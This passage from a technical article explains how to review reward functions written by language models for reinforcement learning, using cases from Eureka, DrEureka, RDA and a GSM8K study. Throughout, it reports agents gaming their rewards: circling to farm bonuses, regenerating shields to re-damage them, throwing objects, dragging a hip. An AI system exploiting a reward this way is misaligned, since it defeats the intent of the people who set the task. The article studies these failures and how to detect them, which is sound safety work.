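The same function subtracted 0.02 per step during the last fifth of the episode. These penalties total 2.56 over the final 128 of 640 steps, but only about 0.008 when discounted to the start of the episode (arithmetic). A penalty hundreds of steps away gives the agent little reason to hurry and does almost nothing to offset a bonus it can collect now.

### Finding the value of finishing

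The generated function may not include the reward for finishing. *Text2Touch* (2025), a study of robot hands that turn objects by touch, notes that Eureka originally added a fixed success bonus to whatever the language model wrote. The scale of generated rewards varies widely, so the same bonus can be large relative to one function and negligible relative to another. In the Text2Touch experiments, agents trained on generated rewards succeeded only when the language model could scale the success bonus and the penalty for ending early. Someone inspecting the code therefore has to find the success bonus and compare it with the other terms, although the experiments don't show that the failing agents were hovering or circling.

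Turcato and colleagues avoid this comparison by fixing the finishing reward in advance. In their system, GPT-4 writes the shaping terms, and a prescribed block of code sets the reward for success to

10 × T × max(sum of the positive terms, 1)

where T is the maximum number of steps in an episode. Their concern is that an agent will otherwise stay in a well-paid state and never finish, which they consider likely when the shaping terms are out of balance. With their settings of T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the finishing reward is at least 10,000. If the positive terms add up to 1 per step, the break-even reward is only 99 (arithmetic), so the rule leaves a margin of about a hundred.

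Their guarantee holds only if every positive term is at least as large at the finish as at any earlier step. This condition can fail when a robot has to put something down, because a bonus for holding the object stops when the gripper lets go. The margin makes up for the lost bonus unless that bonus is very large.

Turcato and colleagues tested the rule on three simple two-dimensional tasks, with ten generated functions per task and ten seeds per function. Agents trained with it solved all three tasks consistently, while agents trained on functions that GPT-4 wrote without it were much less consistent. The study compared success rates, so the results support the rule but don't show that the other agents failed by stalling.

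A repeatable bonus isn't always a mistake. *LERO* (2025), a system for tasks with several agents, includes generated code that adds 10 to the reward when an agent is within 0.1 of its target. If the code checks only the distance, the agent earns this bonus for as long as it stays there. This is appropriate when the task is to reach the target and remain, but if the agent is supposed to do something else next, staying to collect the bonus is an exploit.

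### When the environment refills the bonus

Reading the code isn't always enough to tell whether the agent can earn a bonus twice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, including several in which the environment kept renewing a reward. No language model wrote the reward code in the following cases, so they can't show how often models make this mistake, but the same thing can happen with a generated function.

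In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the reward was the game's score, which included points for hitting targets along the course that reappeared after a while. The agent found a lagoon with three of these targets and circled there, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but its score was on average 20% higher than human players'.

In the StarCraft II case, people wrote the reward, which gave agents points for damaging enemy units. Normally the damage an enemy can take limits that reward. But one faction's shields regenerate, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again.

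Someone who read only these reward rules might have concluded that each target or shield could give its bonus just once. A reviewer therefore also has to check whether anything in the environment resets, refills or reappears. Dharna and colleagues draw the same lesson from CoastRunners, where a different layout of targets would probably have kept the boat from circling.

### Bonuses paid only once

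The usual fix is to give each bonus only once and record that it has been given. In the illustrative function, it is not enough to give the key bonus only when the agent has a key now and had none on the previous step. This stops repeated "pick up" actions from collecting the bonus, but DoorKey also has a "drop" action, so the agent can drop the key and pick it up again, collecting 0.2 on every second step. The return from doing this forever is about 10, down from 20 but still ten times the value of the goal.

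Storing a flag in `state` stops the agent from collecting the bonus again, because the flag stays set after the agent drops the key. In Wang and colleagues' interface, `state` starts empty in each new episode. If the code kept the flag in a variable that never reset, the agent would receive the bonus in only one episode. If the code never set the flag, the bonus would remain repeatable. Both mistakes are easy to test for by running the function on a short sequence of steps in which the agent picks up the key, drops it, picks it up again, and then starts a new episode.

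The code also has to recognise repeats. Dharna and colleagues include an agent that played *Pokémon Red* with a hand-written bonus for new screens. The program stored the screens the agent had seen and gave the bonus only when no stored screen was a close match. Moving water, flowers and characters kept producing slightly different images, so the agent stayed in the first town and watched them. Raising the threshold for what counted as new fixed the problem. A generated function that rewards a robot arm for each new position could fail in the same way if it stored exact coordinates, because any tiny movement would count as new.

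Giving a bonus only once limits how much reward an agent can collect without finishing the task, but the bonus can still change which route is best, as Wang and colleagues point out for milestone bonuses in general. Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 1 in 20 steps, or in 40 steps if it first visits a side room. With γ = 0.99, the direct route has a discounted return of 0.826 and the detour 0.676. A single bonus of 0.2 for entering the side room on step 10 raises the detour's return to 0.858, making it the better route (own calculation).

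A success test would miss this because the agent still reaches the goal every time. Only the length of the episodes would reveal the change. The risk is smaller for milestones that every successful route must include, such as picking up the key in DoorKey, because an agent that takes the direct route collects those bonuses too.

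## Finding wrong signs, weights and misread quantities

A reward function can run without error and still reward the wrong behaviour, even if it contains no bonus that the agent can collect endlessly. A term may have the wrong sign, so that it rewards what it should penalise. Its weight may be so large that it outweighs the reward for the task. Or it may depend on the wrong action or variable, for instance if the code treats a turn as a move.

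A simple test can be used for wrong signs, wrong weights and misread quantities. The reviewer makes up a few short trajectories (sequences of steps), some good and some bad, runs the reward function on each, and checks that the totals are in the right order. If they aren't, printing each term's total helps to find the faulty term.

### A reversed sign

This function is for a robot that starts 1 metre from a goal and moves 0.1 metres per step. It contains a sign error, written by hand for this example:

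```python
# Illustrative code with a deliberate, hand-written sign error
def reward_terms(distance, moved, success, state):
    terms = {
        "progress": distance - state["old_distance"],   # reversed
        "effort": -0.01 if moved else 0.0,
        "success": 10.0 if success else 0.0,
    }
    state["old_distance"] = distance
    return terms, state
```

Here are the undiscounted totals for four ten-step trajectories, listed from best to worst behaviour (arithmetic).

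| Trajectory | Progress | Effort | Success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | −1.00 | −0.10 | 10.00 | 8.90 |
| Walk nine steps toward it, then stop | −0.90 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk away | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The successful walk has the highest total, so a test with one success and one failure would not reveal the error. But the totals rank the three failures in reverse order, and an untrained agent fails almost every time. The agent would learn to walk away from the goal before reaching it. The test therefore needs at least two failures, one clearly better than the other. The progress column then shows which term to fix.

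This is easier if the function returns its terms separately, as Eureka requires. If it returns only their sum, the reviewer has to split up the code first.

First-hand reports of a plain sign error in a generated reward function are hard to find. Wang and colleagues don't include sign errors in their list of failure types for their MiniGrid and robot tasks. Perhaps models rarely make this mistake, or researchers fix it without reporting it.

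### Penalties that make failure attractive

Even when every term has the right sign, the terms can add up to the wrong incentive. Suppose a walking robot loses 0.1 per step, to make it hurry, and receives 10 for reaching a target. Falling over ends the episode. If the robot takes 200 steps to reach the target, its undiscounted total is 10 − 20 = −10. If it falls over at step 5, its total is −0.5, which is 9.5 higher than for reaching the target.

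In general, with a penalty p per step, a success at step N beats a failure at step k only if the success bonus G satisfies

G > p(N − k)

Here the bonus would have to exceed 19.5. The designer could instead cut the penalty below about 0.051 per step, or subtract more than 9.5 for a fall.

The result also depends on how fast the robot is. A success in 50 steps earns 5, and any success in fewer than 105 steps scores higher than the early fall (arithmetic). A slower success can therefore score no better than falling, and a robot in training is slow at first. Someone who tested only an ideal run against a fall would approve this function, so the hand-made trajectories should include a slow success.

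Discounting makes the problem worse, because the penalties start immediately and the bonus comes late. With γ = 0.99, the 200-step success has a return of about −7.3 and the early fall about −0.5, so the bonus would have to exceed 60 for success to have the higher return. Even a bonus that large would not help an agent that has never succeeded, because in its experience trying for 200 steps gives a much lower return than falling over at once.

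A bonus for staying alive can offset the penalty. The standard reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, combines such a bonus with a reward for forward speed and a penalty for control effort. In the example above, a bonus of 0.1 per step would exactly cancel the penalty, but it would also remove the incentive to finish quickly. A larger bonus would reward the robot for standing still.

DoorKey doesn't have this problem, because the agent can end an episode early only by reaching the goal. In LavaGap, the agent can also end it by stepping into lava. One should therefore list the ways an episode can end before inspecting a step penalty.

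### Three failed rewards for mathematics

The best-documented cases of generated terms that reward the wrong thing come from training a language model on mathematics. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 reward functions. They used each one to train a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for 500 steps on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The smaller model writes its working in one marked section and its answer in another.

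Kimi K2 wrote all 50 candidates. Each run added the candidate's score to three fixed base rewards for correct formatting and the right answer.

The study ranks the candidates by F1, which combines the share of given answers that are right with a measure of how often the model gives an answer in the required format. Since the study counts every test question as right, wrong or unanswered, F1 depends only on accuracy a, the share of all questions answered correctly:

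F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

Training on the base rewards alone gave an F1 of 0.609, or 43.8% of questions right. The best candidate reached 0.787, or 64.9%. Three candidates did far worse than no addition at all:

| Reward function | What it rewards | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `efficiency_vs_accuracy` | +5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of working, less for longer correct working | 0.059 | 3.0% |
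| `thinking_no_answer_leak` | −1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the working, otherwise +1 | 0.105 | 5.5% |
| `thinking_length_range` | +3 for 100 to 400 characters of working, otherwise −1 | 0.172 | 9.4% |

Ahmadi and colleagues blame "aggressive penalty terms with no correctness gate", meaning penalties that apply whether or not the answer is right. They say these terms dominated training before the model had found any behaviour that earned a high reward.

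We can test this diagnosis by scoring a few made-up responses. A response with perfect formatting earns 5 from the base rewards. A correct answer adds 3, an answer within 10% of the correct one adds 0.9, and an answer that is clearly wrong subtracts 1.5. The table gives the totals we calculated with two of the failed rewards added.

| Response | Base only | With `thinking_no_answer_leak` | With `thinking_length_range` |
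|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 characters of working that contain the answer | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Within 10%, 300 characters without the correct answer | 5.9 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| Clearly wrong, 300 characters without the correct answer | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The diagnosis fits `thinking_length_range` well, because its weight is large enough to outweigh correctness. With this reward added, a near miss with short working scores higher than a correct answer with long working, and even a clearly wrong answer with short working comes within half a point. Ignoring credit for near misses, working beyond 400 characters would earn more reward only if it raised accuracy by about 89 percentage points. If the function instead gave the +3 only for correct answers, and nothing otherwise, short working would earn more only if it kept at least 60% of the accuracy of long working. A correctness condition would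 have helped a lot, although a limit of 400 characters could still be too tight for hard problems.

With `thinking_no_answer_leak`, the correct response still scores higher than the near miss, but only by 0.1. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that the term was meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its working. However, the model being trained is given only the question, so it has no answer to copy. When the correct number appears in the working, it is usually because the model has calculated it. The term therefore penalises successful working and rewards working that never reaches the answer. The minus sign is where the designer intended it, but the code measures the wrong quantity, so the term in effect has the wrong sign. A plain text search would also find an answer of 5 inside the number 15.

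The diagnosis does not fit `efficiency_vs_accuracy`. Ahmadi and colleagues describe this function as rewarding only correct answers, so it already has a correctness condition, and they mention no penalty. They argue that the condition became irrelevant because correct answers almost never occurred early in training. But in that case the model would almost never have received the bonus, so the bonus couldn't have pushed it toward short working.

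The final policy did poorly even under this reward. It wrote almost no working, answered 99.3% of the questions and got 1,270 of 1,319 wrong. Without credit for near misses, its average total would be about 3.8, while a model with 43.8% accuracy would average at least 5.5 (arithmetic). If the description of the reward is complete, this was a failure to learn rather than an exploit. One guess is that the bonus first shortened the working on easy questions and the habit then spread to harder ones. Or the code may also reward something that the description leaves out. Running the released function on one short wrong answer would settle this.

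The top-ranked of the 50 candidates, `thinking_steps_count`, is also evidence against the diagnosis. It gives +3 for at least three lines of working, less for fewer, and −1 for none. It has the same range as `thinking_length_range`, and neither has a correctness condition. The model trained on it wrote about six lines on average, twice what it needed for the full bonus, and its correct responses had more lines than its incorrect ones.

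A better explanation is that all three failed rewards discouraged the model from writing out the working it needed, while the best one encouraged it. Still, this explanation rests on only three failures, and the study reports repeat runs with different seeds for only one combination of rewards, which was not one of the failures.

The training algorithm can also give a small term a large effect. Ahmadi and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question, in this case four. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four answers are equally wrong and equally well formatted, but only one has working of the preferred length. Only the length term then differs between them, and the division scales that difference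 up. Cutting the term's weight to a hundredth would leave the scores almost unchanged. With GRPO, a reviewer therefore needs to check which term separates the responses when they all fail, as well as compare the weights.

The base rewards were on in all three failed runs and didn't prevent the collapses. Ahmadi and colleagues recommend keeping them on at all times as a safeguard, which may still be sensible. Adding other generated rewards didn't reduce the damage. When they trained on five randomly drawn candidates, F1 fell to 0.047, which they attribute mainly to `efficiency_vs_accuracy` being among the five.

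### Misread actions and fields

In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. Wang and colleagues found generated functions that confused these numbers. Their refinement prompt warns that the numbers are not directions, which suggests how the mistake arises: in a grid world it is natural to read "left" and "right" as moves. Here is an illustration:

```python
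# Illustrative code
if action == 1:          # intended: move right, toward the door
    shaped += 0.02
```

Action 1 exists, so the code passes validation, and the agent earns the bonus by spinning on the spot.

Some functions also read fields of the `info` dictionary that did not exist. Reading a missing field with `info["door_open"]` stops the program, and the validator reports the error. Reading it with `info.get("door_open", False)` causes no error and always returns `False`, so a bonus for opening the door would never be given, and a penalty for a closed door would always apply. The functions that Wang and colleagues print use this second form throughout.

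The prompt's wording may contribute to the confusion over actions. The generation prompt that Wang and colleagues print labels actions 0 and 1 as left and right, without saying that they only turn the agent. Describing each action by its effect and listing every field the code may read would remove an obvious source of error, although code that reads the interface correctly can still reward the wrong behaviour.

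Extra information can also make a reward function worse, since a field can be documented and read correctly but still be a poor sign of progress. When Wang and colleagues removed the text about recent events from both the prompt and the `info` dictionary on KeyCorridor, success after refinement rose from 55.2% to 86.8%, with five seeds in each condition. From reading the generated code, they suspect that messages about irrelevant objects had led the model to reward the wrong events. Removing the text made little difference on DoorKey.

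Hand-made trajectories can catch these errors, but not if the reviewer types in the observations and action numbers from memory. Someone who also believes that action 1 means "move right" will write test data that agrees with the faulty code. It is safer to write only a list of actions, run them in the real environment, and record what it returns. For DoorKey, useful trajectories would be a full solution, one that stops after the agent picks up the key, and one that only turns in place.

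The next step is to compare each term's total with what the term is supposed to do. A term that stays at zero while the agent does exactly what it should reward is as suspicious as one with the wrong sign. Wang and colleagues print a refined DoorKey function that they describe as tracking the agent's progress across the grid to guide exploration. The code stores the furthest column reached before and after the door opens, but never adds anything to the reward for that progress. The agent trained on this function still succeeded 99% of the time, so its success rate gave no reason to look for a missing bonus.

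## Finding constraints the reward leaves out

A reward function can describe the goal correctly and leave out everything about how the agent should get there. Suppose a robot arm has to move a glass 0.3 metres across a table, and an episode lasts 50 steps:

```python
# Illustrative code
r = 1.0 if distance < 0.05 else -distance   # glass to target, in metres
```

An arm that slides the glass gently, at 0.02 metres per step, comes within range on step 13 and collects a calculated total of 36.0 before discounting. An arm that shoves it at 0.1 metres per step gets there on step 3 and collects 47.7. The shove might break the glass, but nothing in the code depends on force, so the rougher arm scores higher.

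The reviewer has to notice that a term is missing, because the checks for repeatable bonuses and wrong signs don't detect this problem. The only repeatable reward is for keeping the glass at the target, which is the task, and an arm that never gets it there ends with a negative total, far below the totals of both arms above. A success test doesn't help either if it checks only the glass's final position.

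*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) measures the effect of a missing constraint in a simulated four-legged robot. When the robot trained on forward speed alone, its body tilted by more than 30 degrees, and the estimated probability of exceeding the tilt limits was 0.85. With a fixed penalty for tilting, the robot stayed within the limits throughout training.

### Why search can make it worse

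Eureka and similar systems keep the candidate reward function whose agent gets the highest task score. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this favours functions without safety terms. A simulated robot can often raise its score by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally. A penalty on motor torque would discourage that and lower the score, so the search would select a candidate without one.

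Suppose a language model writes 16 candidate reward functions, each with an independent 90% chance of including a torque penalty. Suppose also that the penalty always lowers the task score and that the candidates are otherwise equal. There is an 81% chance that at least one candidate lacks the penalty, and such a candidate would score highest. Selecting by task score would therefore usually drop the penalty, even though the language model usually includes it.

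Real candidates differ in many other ways, though, and Ma and colleagues argue for this selection effect without counting how many candidates had safety terms or how often those candidates lost. One of their own examples shows the opposite. When they trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, the task score was the time it stayed on. During the search, GPT-4 raised the weight on smooth movement from 0.1 to 0.5, and in the final function it was 1.0. Smooth movement probably helps a robot stay on a ball, so the smoothness term would have lowered the task score little or not at all. The prompt had also asked for smooth movement. Selection should only disfavor safety terms that lower the task score.

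### What DrEureka's safety instruction did

To counter the effect, Ma and colleagues put the safety requirements into the prompt. In their main test, a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, had to run forward at 2 metres per second. One prompt gave only that task, while the other added that the policy should be "as steady and stable as possible with minimal action rate", that the torso should stay level and near a height of 0.34 metres, and that the legs should move smoothly and avoid their joint limits.

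The final reward function from the short prompt was

exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 × (change in action) − 0.25 × (rotation speed of the body)

where v is the forward speed. It does include two terms for steady movement, so the search hadn't removed every safety term. But torso height and joint limits don't appear in it at all. A robot that runs with its hip on the floor loses nothing directly.

With the longer prompt, GPT-4 wrote a function that multiplies five factors, for speed, torso height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. Because the factors are multiplied, the robot can't make up for bad posture with more speed. A torso 0.1 metres too low cuts that step's reward by 39% (my calculation), and any joint past its limit reduces it to zero.

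Ma and colleagues trained policies on both functions in simulation, with three random seeds per configuration, and then ran them on the real robot along a 5-metre track. The speeds are in metres per second.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Without it | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The policy from the short prompt was faster in simulation, where it ran with three feet and the hip dragging on the ground. On the real track it fell on its face at the starting line. The other policy covered an average of 4.17 metres.

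The task score for this robot depends only on how close its speed is to 2 metres per second. The robot would score 0.89 per timestep at a steady 1.83 metres per second and 0.70 at a steady 1.70 (calculated values). A search that compared these two policies by task score would therefore keep the faster one, which can't take a step in the real world.

This is good evidence that a simulated score can rank two reward functions in the wrong order. It is weaker evidence that the safety instruction helps, because the comparison uses only one final function per prompt, on one task, and functions written from the same prompt can differ a great deal. The simulator also contributed to the wrong ranking, since the dragging gait worked only in simulation. Varying friction, mass and other physical properties during training raised the average real-world speed with the safety instruction from 1.21 to 1.66,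 compared with 1.32 for a set-up designed by people.

One could instead run the search without any instruction and add safety penalties to the winning function. Ma and colleagues object that someone would have to define the penalties by hand, and that adding them afterwards doesn't account for how they interact with the existing terms, so a penalty on too large a scale could make the robot overly cautious. They didn't test this alternative. The first objection also partly applies to their own method, because a person wrote the torso height and the joint limits into the prompt. The language model then chose the form and weight of each term.

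### Judging the recorded behaviour

A task score can also miss requirements that the instruction states. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. Eureka's method produced a policy that got the package to the goal in 95% of episodes, but by throwing it.

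Eureka's feedback consists of numbers, which can look alike for a throw and a push. Lee and colleagues' system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), also uses images of the behaviour. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions. After training, it receives images from three recorded episodes per function, along with the values of the reward terms, and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 with a written explanation. The system keeps the function with the best average score, not the best success rate, and has GPT-5 revise it, for five rounds in total.

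On the package task, one early policy leaned its torso against the box instead of using its hands. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and changed the code to multiply the rewards for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. Pushing with one hand or with the chest then earned little, however fast the box moved.

Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a humanoid, with three seeds per task. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same training budget. To measure alignment, meaning how well the behaviour follows the instruction, they had a different model, GPT-4.1, watch five videos per policy and rate each one four times from 1 to 5. They then rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. These are the results for the humanoid:

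| Task | Alignment, RDA | Alignment, Eureka | Success, RDA | Success, Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver a package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Open a door and exit | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball layup | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The package task supports the method well. Both policies nearly always deliver the package, and the ratings differ in the way the videos do.

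The basketball result is harder to believe. GPT-4.1 gave RDA's policy a perfect 5 although the ball never went in. Its instructions define a 5 as performing all actions and reaching all goals. Lee and colleagues themselves say that the rewards for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. Recalculating without this task gives an average alignment of 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka, which shrinks the gap from 0.23 to 0.14.

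The two methods were close on the tabletop tasks. RDA averaged 0.95 on alignment and 0.90 on success, and Eureka averaged 0.87 on both. Most of the difference comes from two tasks. Only RDA learned to plug in a charger. When the arm had to stand a peg upright, both methods always succeeded, but Eureka's policy scored only 0.46 on alignment. Eureka did better on both measures at stacking cubes and inserting a peg.

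A further test on the charger and package tasks suggests that watching the behaviour causes the gain in alignment. Alignment averaged 0.35 with numerical feedback alone. When Lee and colleagues added the analysis of recorded episodes, average alignment rose to 0.82 and success rose from 0.55 to 0.83.

The ratings may not be precise. Lee and colleagues write that they divided the 1-to-5 ratings by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet they report scores as low as 0. They also don't report checking the ratings against human viewers. And a video can't show how hard a gripper squeezes or how hot a motor gets, so requirements like these need a measurement.

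### Success and safety measured separately

Two students took such measurements in a 2025 course project at Stanford. They had GPT-4o write rewards for a simulated robot arm that either picks up and places an object or slides it to a target. This is student work on two tasks, and they don't report how much the results varied across training seeds, so the numbers are best treated as examples of what can happen.

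The students compared a reward written in a single attempt with one refined in the style of Eureka. They also tried three remedies. The first penalized large actions, jerky movement and other signs of rough handling. The second pulled the policy toward another policy trained only on the sparse reward. The third used the lowest of three generated rewards at each step. Each policy trained for up to 500,000 steps and then ran for 100 test episodes. The last two columns show how often the commanded action was too large or changed too abruptly. All values are percentages.

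| Task and reward | Success | Large actions | Abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, written in one go | 37 | 34.1 | 31.8 |
| Pick and place, refined | 52 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| Pick and place, pull toward second policy | 93 | 23.3 | 57.5 |
| Pick and place, lowest of three rewards | 4 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Pick and place, physical penalties | 3 | 59.2 | 0.1 |
| Slide, written in one go | 14 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
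| Slide, refined | 64 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Slide, pull toward second policy | 58 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| Slide, lowest of three rewards | 52 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Slide, physical penalties | 62 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The policy with the highest pick-and-place success rate, 93%, also moved far more abruptly than the refined policy it improved on. Someone choosing by success rate alone would have picked it without noticing the abrupt motion.

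Refinement reduced large actions on both tasks and made abrupt changes more frequent only on the sliding task. This is some evidence against the idea that search always comes at the expense of safety, although the students refined their rewards on a much smaller scale than Eureka or DrEureka did.

They also measured how closely an episode's reward tracked success. For the first sliding reward, the correlation was 0.28, and refinement raised it to 0.87. For the pick-and-place policy with physical penalties, the correlation was 0.99, but the policy succeeded only 3% of the time. The reward was higher for the rare successes than for the failures, but it was still very hard to learn from. We therefore can't tell from a high correlation whether an agent will learn the task or handle the object gently.

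### When the safety penalty takes over

Adding penalties can solve the problem. It nearly did on the sliding task, where large actions fell by three quarters and the success rate fell by only two percentage points. But penalties can also stop the agent from doing the task at all, as happened when the students made the same ones ten times heavier and success at sliding fell to 0%.

A simple model shows how the weight matters. Suppose a robot that moves at speed v earns v per step and loses λv² for effort. Its best speed is 1/(2λ), which is 2 metres per second when λ = 0.25 and 0.2 when λ = 2.5. With the larger weight the robot barely moves, and more training won't change that because barely moving is the best policy under its reward.

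Terms unrelated to effort can have the same effect. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) describes an experiment that varied the weights of ordinary shaping terms from a tenth to ten times their normal values. With heavy weights, the humanoid did well on the shaping terms but worse on the rewards for the actual task, and a reward for staying upright did the most harm.

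A penalty may also lead the agent to put off the task. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot received its main reward at the end of the episode and penalties before then, which were larger while it walked. Discounting makes later penalties count for less, so the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint to the target. The designers added a small penalty for standing still far from the target.

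An agent can fail under heavy penalties without becoming cautious. The students describe their pick-and-place robot as too conservative, but the penalties raised the share of cases in which it commanded too large an action from 15.5% to 59.2%, while almost eliminating abrupt changes, the other safety measure. The robot seems to have settled on large, steady actions that didn't pick anything up.

The weight of any penalty determines how much progress is traded for safety, and nobody knows the right weight beforehand. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) avoids much of this problem by giving the training algorithm explicit constraints alongside the reward. The engineer sets a limit, such as a maximum joint speed, instead of deciding how much reward to subtract for a violation. Kim and colleagues trained several legged robots this way, in simulation and for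 the real world, and had to tune only one reward coefficient.

### Turning requirements into limits

Stating limits is useful even if the training algorithm can't enforce them, because one can still test the trained policy against them. The work starts before anyone reads the reward code. The reviewer asks in what ways a robot could pass the success test and still have done something unacceptable: damaged the object, damaged itself, hit something nearby, or ignored the manner that the instruction asked for. Each answer then needs a quantity that the simulator or a sensor can record, and a limit. For DrEureka's running robot, the list might look like this, with invented limits:

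| Requirement | What to measure | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| The torso stays up | Its height at every step | Within 0.05 m of 0.34 m |
| The feet don't drag | Speed of a foot while it touches the ground | Below 0.1 m/s |
| The motors stay within their rating | Highest torque of each motor | 80% of the rated maximum |
| The robot makes progress | Average forward speed | At least 1 m/s |

The last row is included because a robot that stands still meets the other three limits. For force and torque, the highest value matters more than the average, because one hard blow can break a glass even if the arm is gentle for the rest of the episode.

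The checks should be in a separate file from the reward function, and the language model that revises the reward shouldn't be able to edit them. A language model can still help write them. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) prompts one to write a function that returns 1 for an unsafe observation and 0 for a safe one, and to be a little conservative by counting near-violations as unsafe. This caution is sensible for a warning, but it can make the limits so strict that no useful policy passes.

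It therefore helps to run the checks on recordings first. A good demonstration by a person or a trusted older controller should pass, and a deliberately rough one should fail. If the good demonstration fails, the limit is too tight or the code measures the wrong thing. *ENPIRE* (2026) does something similar on real robots. Its coding agents write the success test and tune it on a few minutes of recorded successful and failed attempts.

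The number to compare after training is the share of episodes that succeed without breaking any limit. It can't be calculated from the success and violation rates alone. If a policy succeeds in 93% of episodes and breaks a limit in 40%, the share of clean successes could be anywhere from 53% to 60%. The number of test episodes also matters. Even with no violations in 100 episodes, the true violation rate could still be around 3%.

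A search over reward functions should first discard the candidates whose policies break the limits too often, then rank the rest by success. This removes the advantage of leaving out safety terms. But the search now also selects for meeting the limits, and it may find a policy that stays just inside all of them and causes some harm nobody listed. Someone should still watch a few episodes of the winning policy.

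On a real robot, some limits have to apply during training as well as afterwards. In *ENPIRE*, leaving the safe range of positions or movements immediately counts as a failure and resets the robot. This protects the hardware, but it also gives the agent a new way to end an episode early, so the reviewer has to recheck any step penalty once the limits are in place.

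## Detecting an exploit in a trial training run

Reading the code and scoring made-up trajectories can catch only the exploits a reviewer thinks of. A short trial run can reveal others, because the training algorithm tries far more behaviours than a person would write down. The main sign of an exploit is that the generated reward rises during the trial run while the success rate doesn't.

### What to record

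The trial run should use the same environment, discount factor and learning settings as the full training run. For every episode, it should log the result of the success test, the total reward from the generated function and the total from each of its terms. The invented example below shows undiscounted averages per episode for a DoorKey reward function that adds 0.02 for each forward action and a one-time 0.2 for picking up the key.

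| Episodes | Success | Generated reward | Forward bonus | Key bonus | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1% | 1.87 | 1.83 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 201–300 | 3% | 5.47 | 5.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 401–500 | 2% | 9.63 | 9.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The generated reward grows fivefold, almost entirely because of the forward bonus, while success hardly changes. The key bonus rises and then falls, so by the end the agent picks up the key less often than it did halfway through. The agent is probably walking in circles, but pushing against a wall most of the time could produce the same numbers, so someone still has to watch a few episodes.

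*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models, also recommends checking the reward components and the behaviour first when reward rises and the evaluation score falls. In one of the training runs the book draws on, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

It helps to save the policy at several points during the trial run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that anyone who compares only the first and last policies can mistake the point when a shortcut becomes obvious for the point when it first appears. To date a shortcut convincingly, the paper requires a period when the behaviour is rare, a period when it rises sharply, and evidence that training still rewards it afterwards. This advice is based on a few cases with language models, but it carries over easily. If the agent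 starts moving in circles at about episode 150, the reward term that starts rising at about the same time is the one to inspect.

The log can also show whether the reward function gives failure a higher return than success, but the rewards need to be discounted first. If three steps in four earn the forward bonus, the calculated undiscounted return is 9.60 for an agent that circles for all 640 steps and 1.45 for one that reaches a goal worth 1 on step 30. With γ = 0.99, circling still earns more, but only by about a third.

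```python
# Illustrative code
def failures_above_success(episodes, benchmark, gamma):
    # benchmark: discounted return of a good successful episode
    failed = [ep for ep in episodes if ep["success"] is False]
    higher = 0
    for ep in failed:
        total = sum(gamma**t * r for t, r in enumerate(ep["rewards"]))
        higher += total > benchmark
    return higher, len(failed)
```

If the trial run contains no good successful episode to use as a benchmark, a hand-made one will do. If many failed episodes score above the benchmark, the reward function needs repair. If none do, the agent may only need more training.

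### The rules in the MiniGrid study

Wang and colleagues automate part of this check. After each 500-episode probe, their program compares the average generated reward per episode with the success rate and adds a warning to the language model's next prompt if one of these rules applies:

| Warning | Average reward | Success rate | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible exploit | Above 0.5 | Below 0.2 | None |
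| Shaping may be too weak | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 | None |
| Learning has stalled | Any | Between 0.1 and 0.7 | More than 1,000 episodes, and success improved by less than 0.05 |

The last rule never fired in the standard MiniGrid experiments, because their probes were only half as long as it requires.

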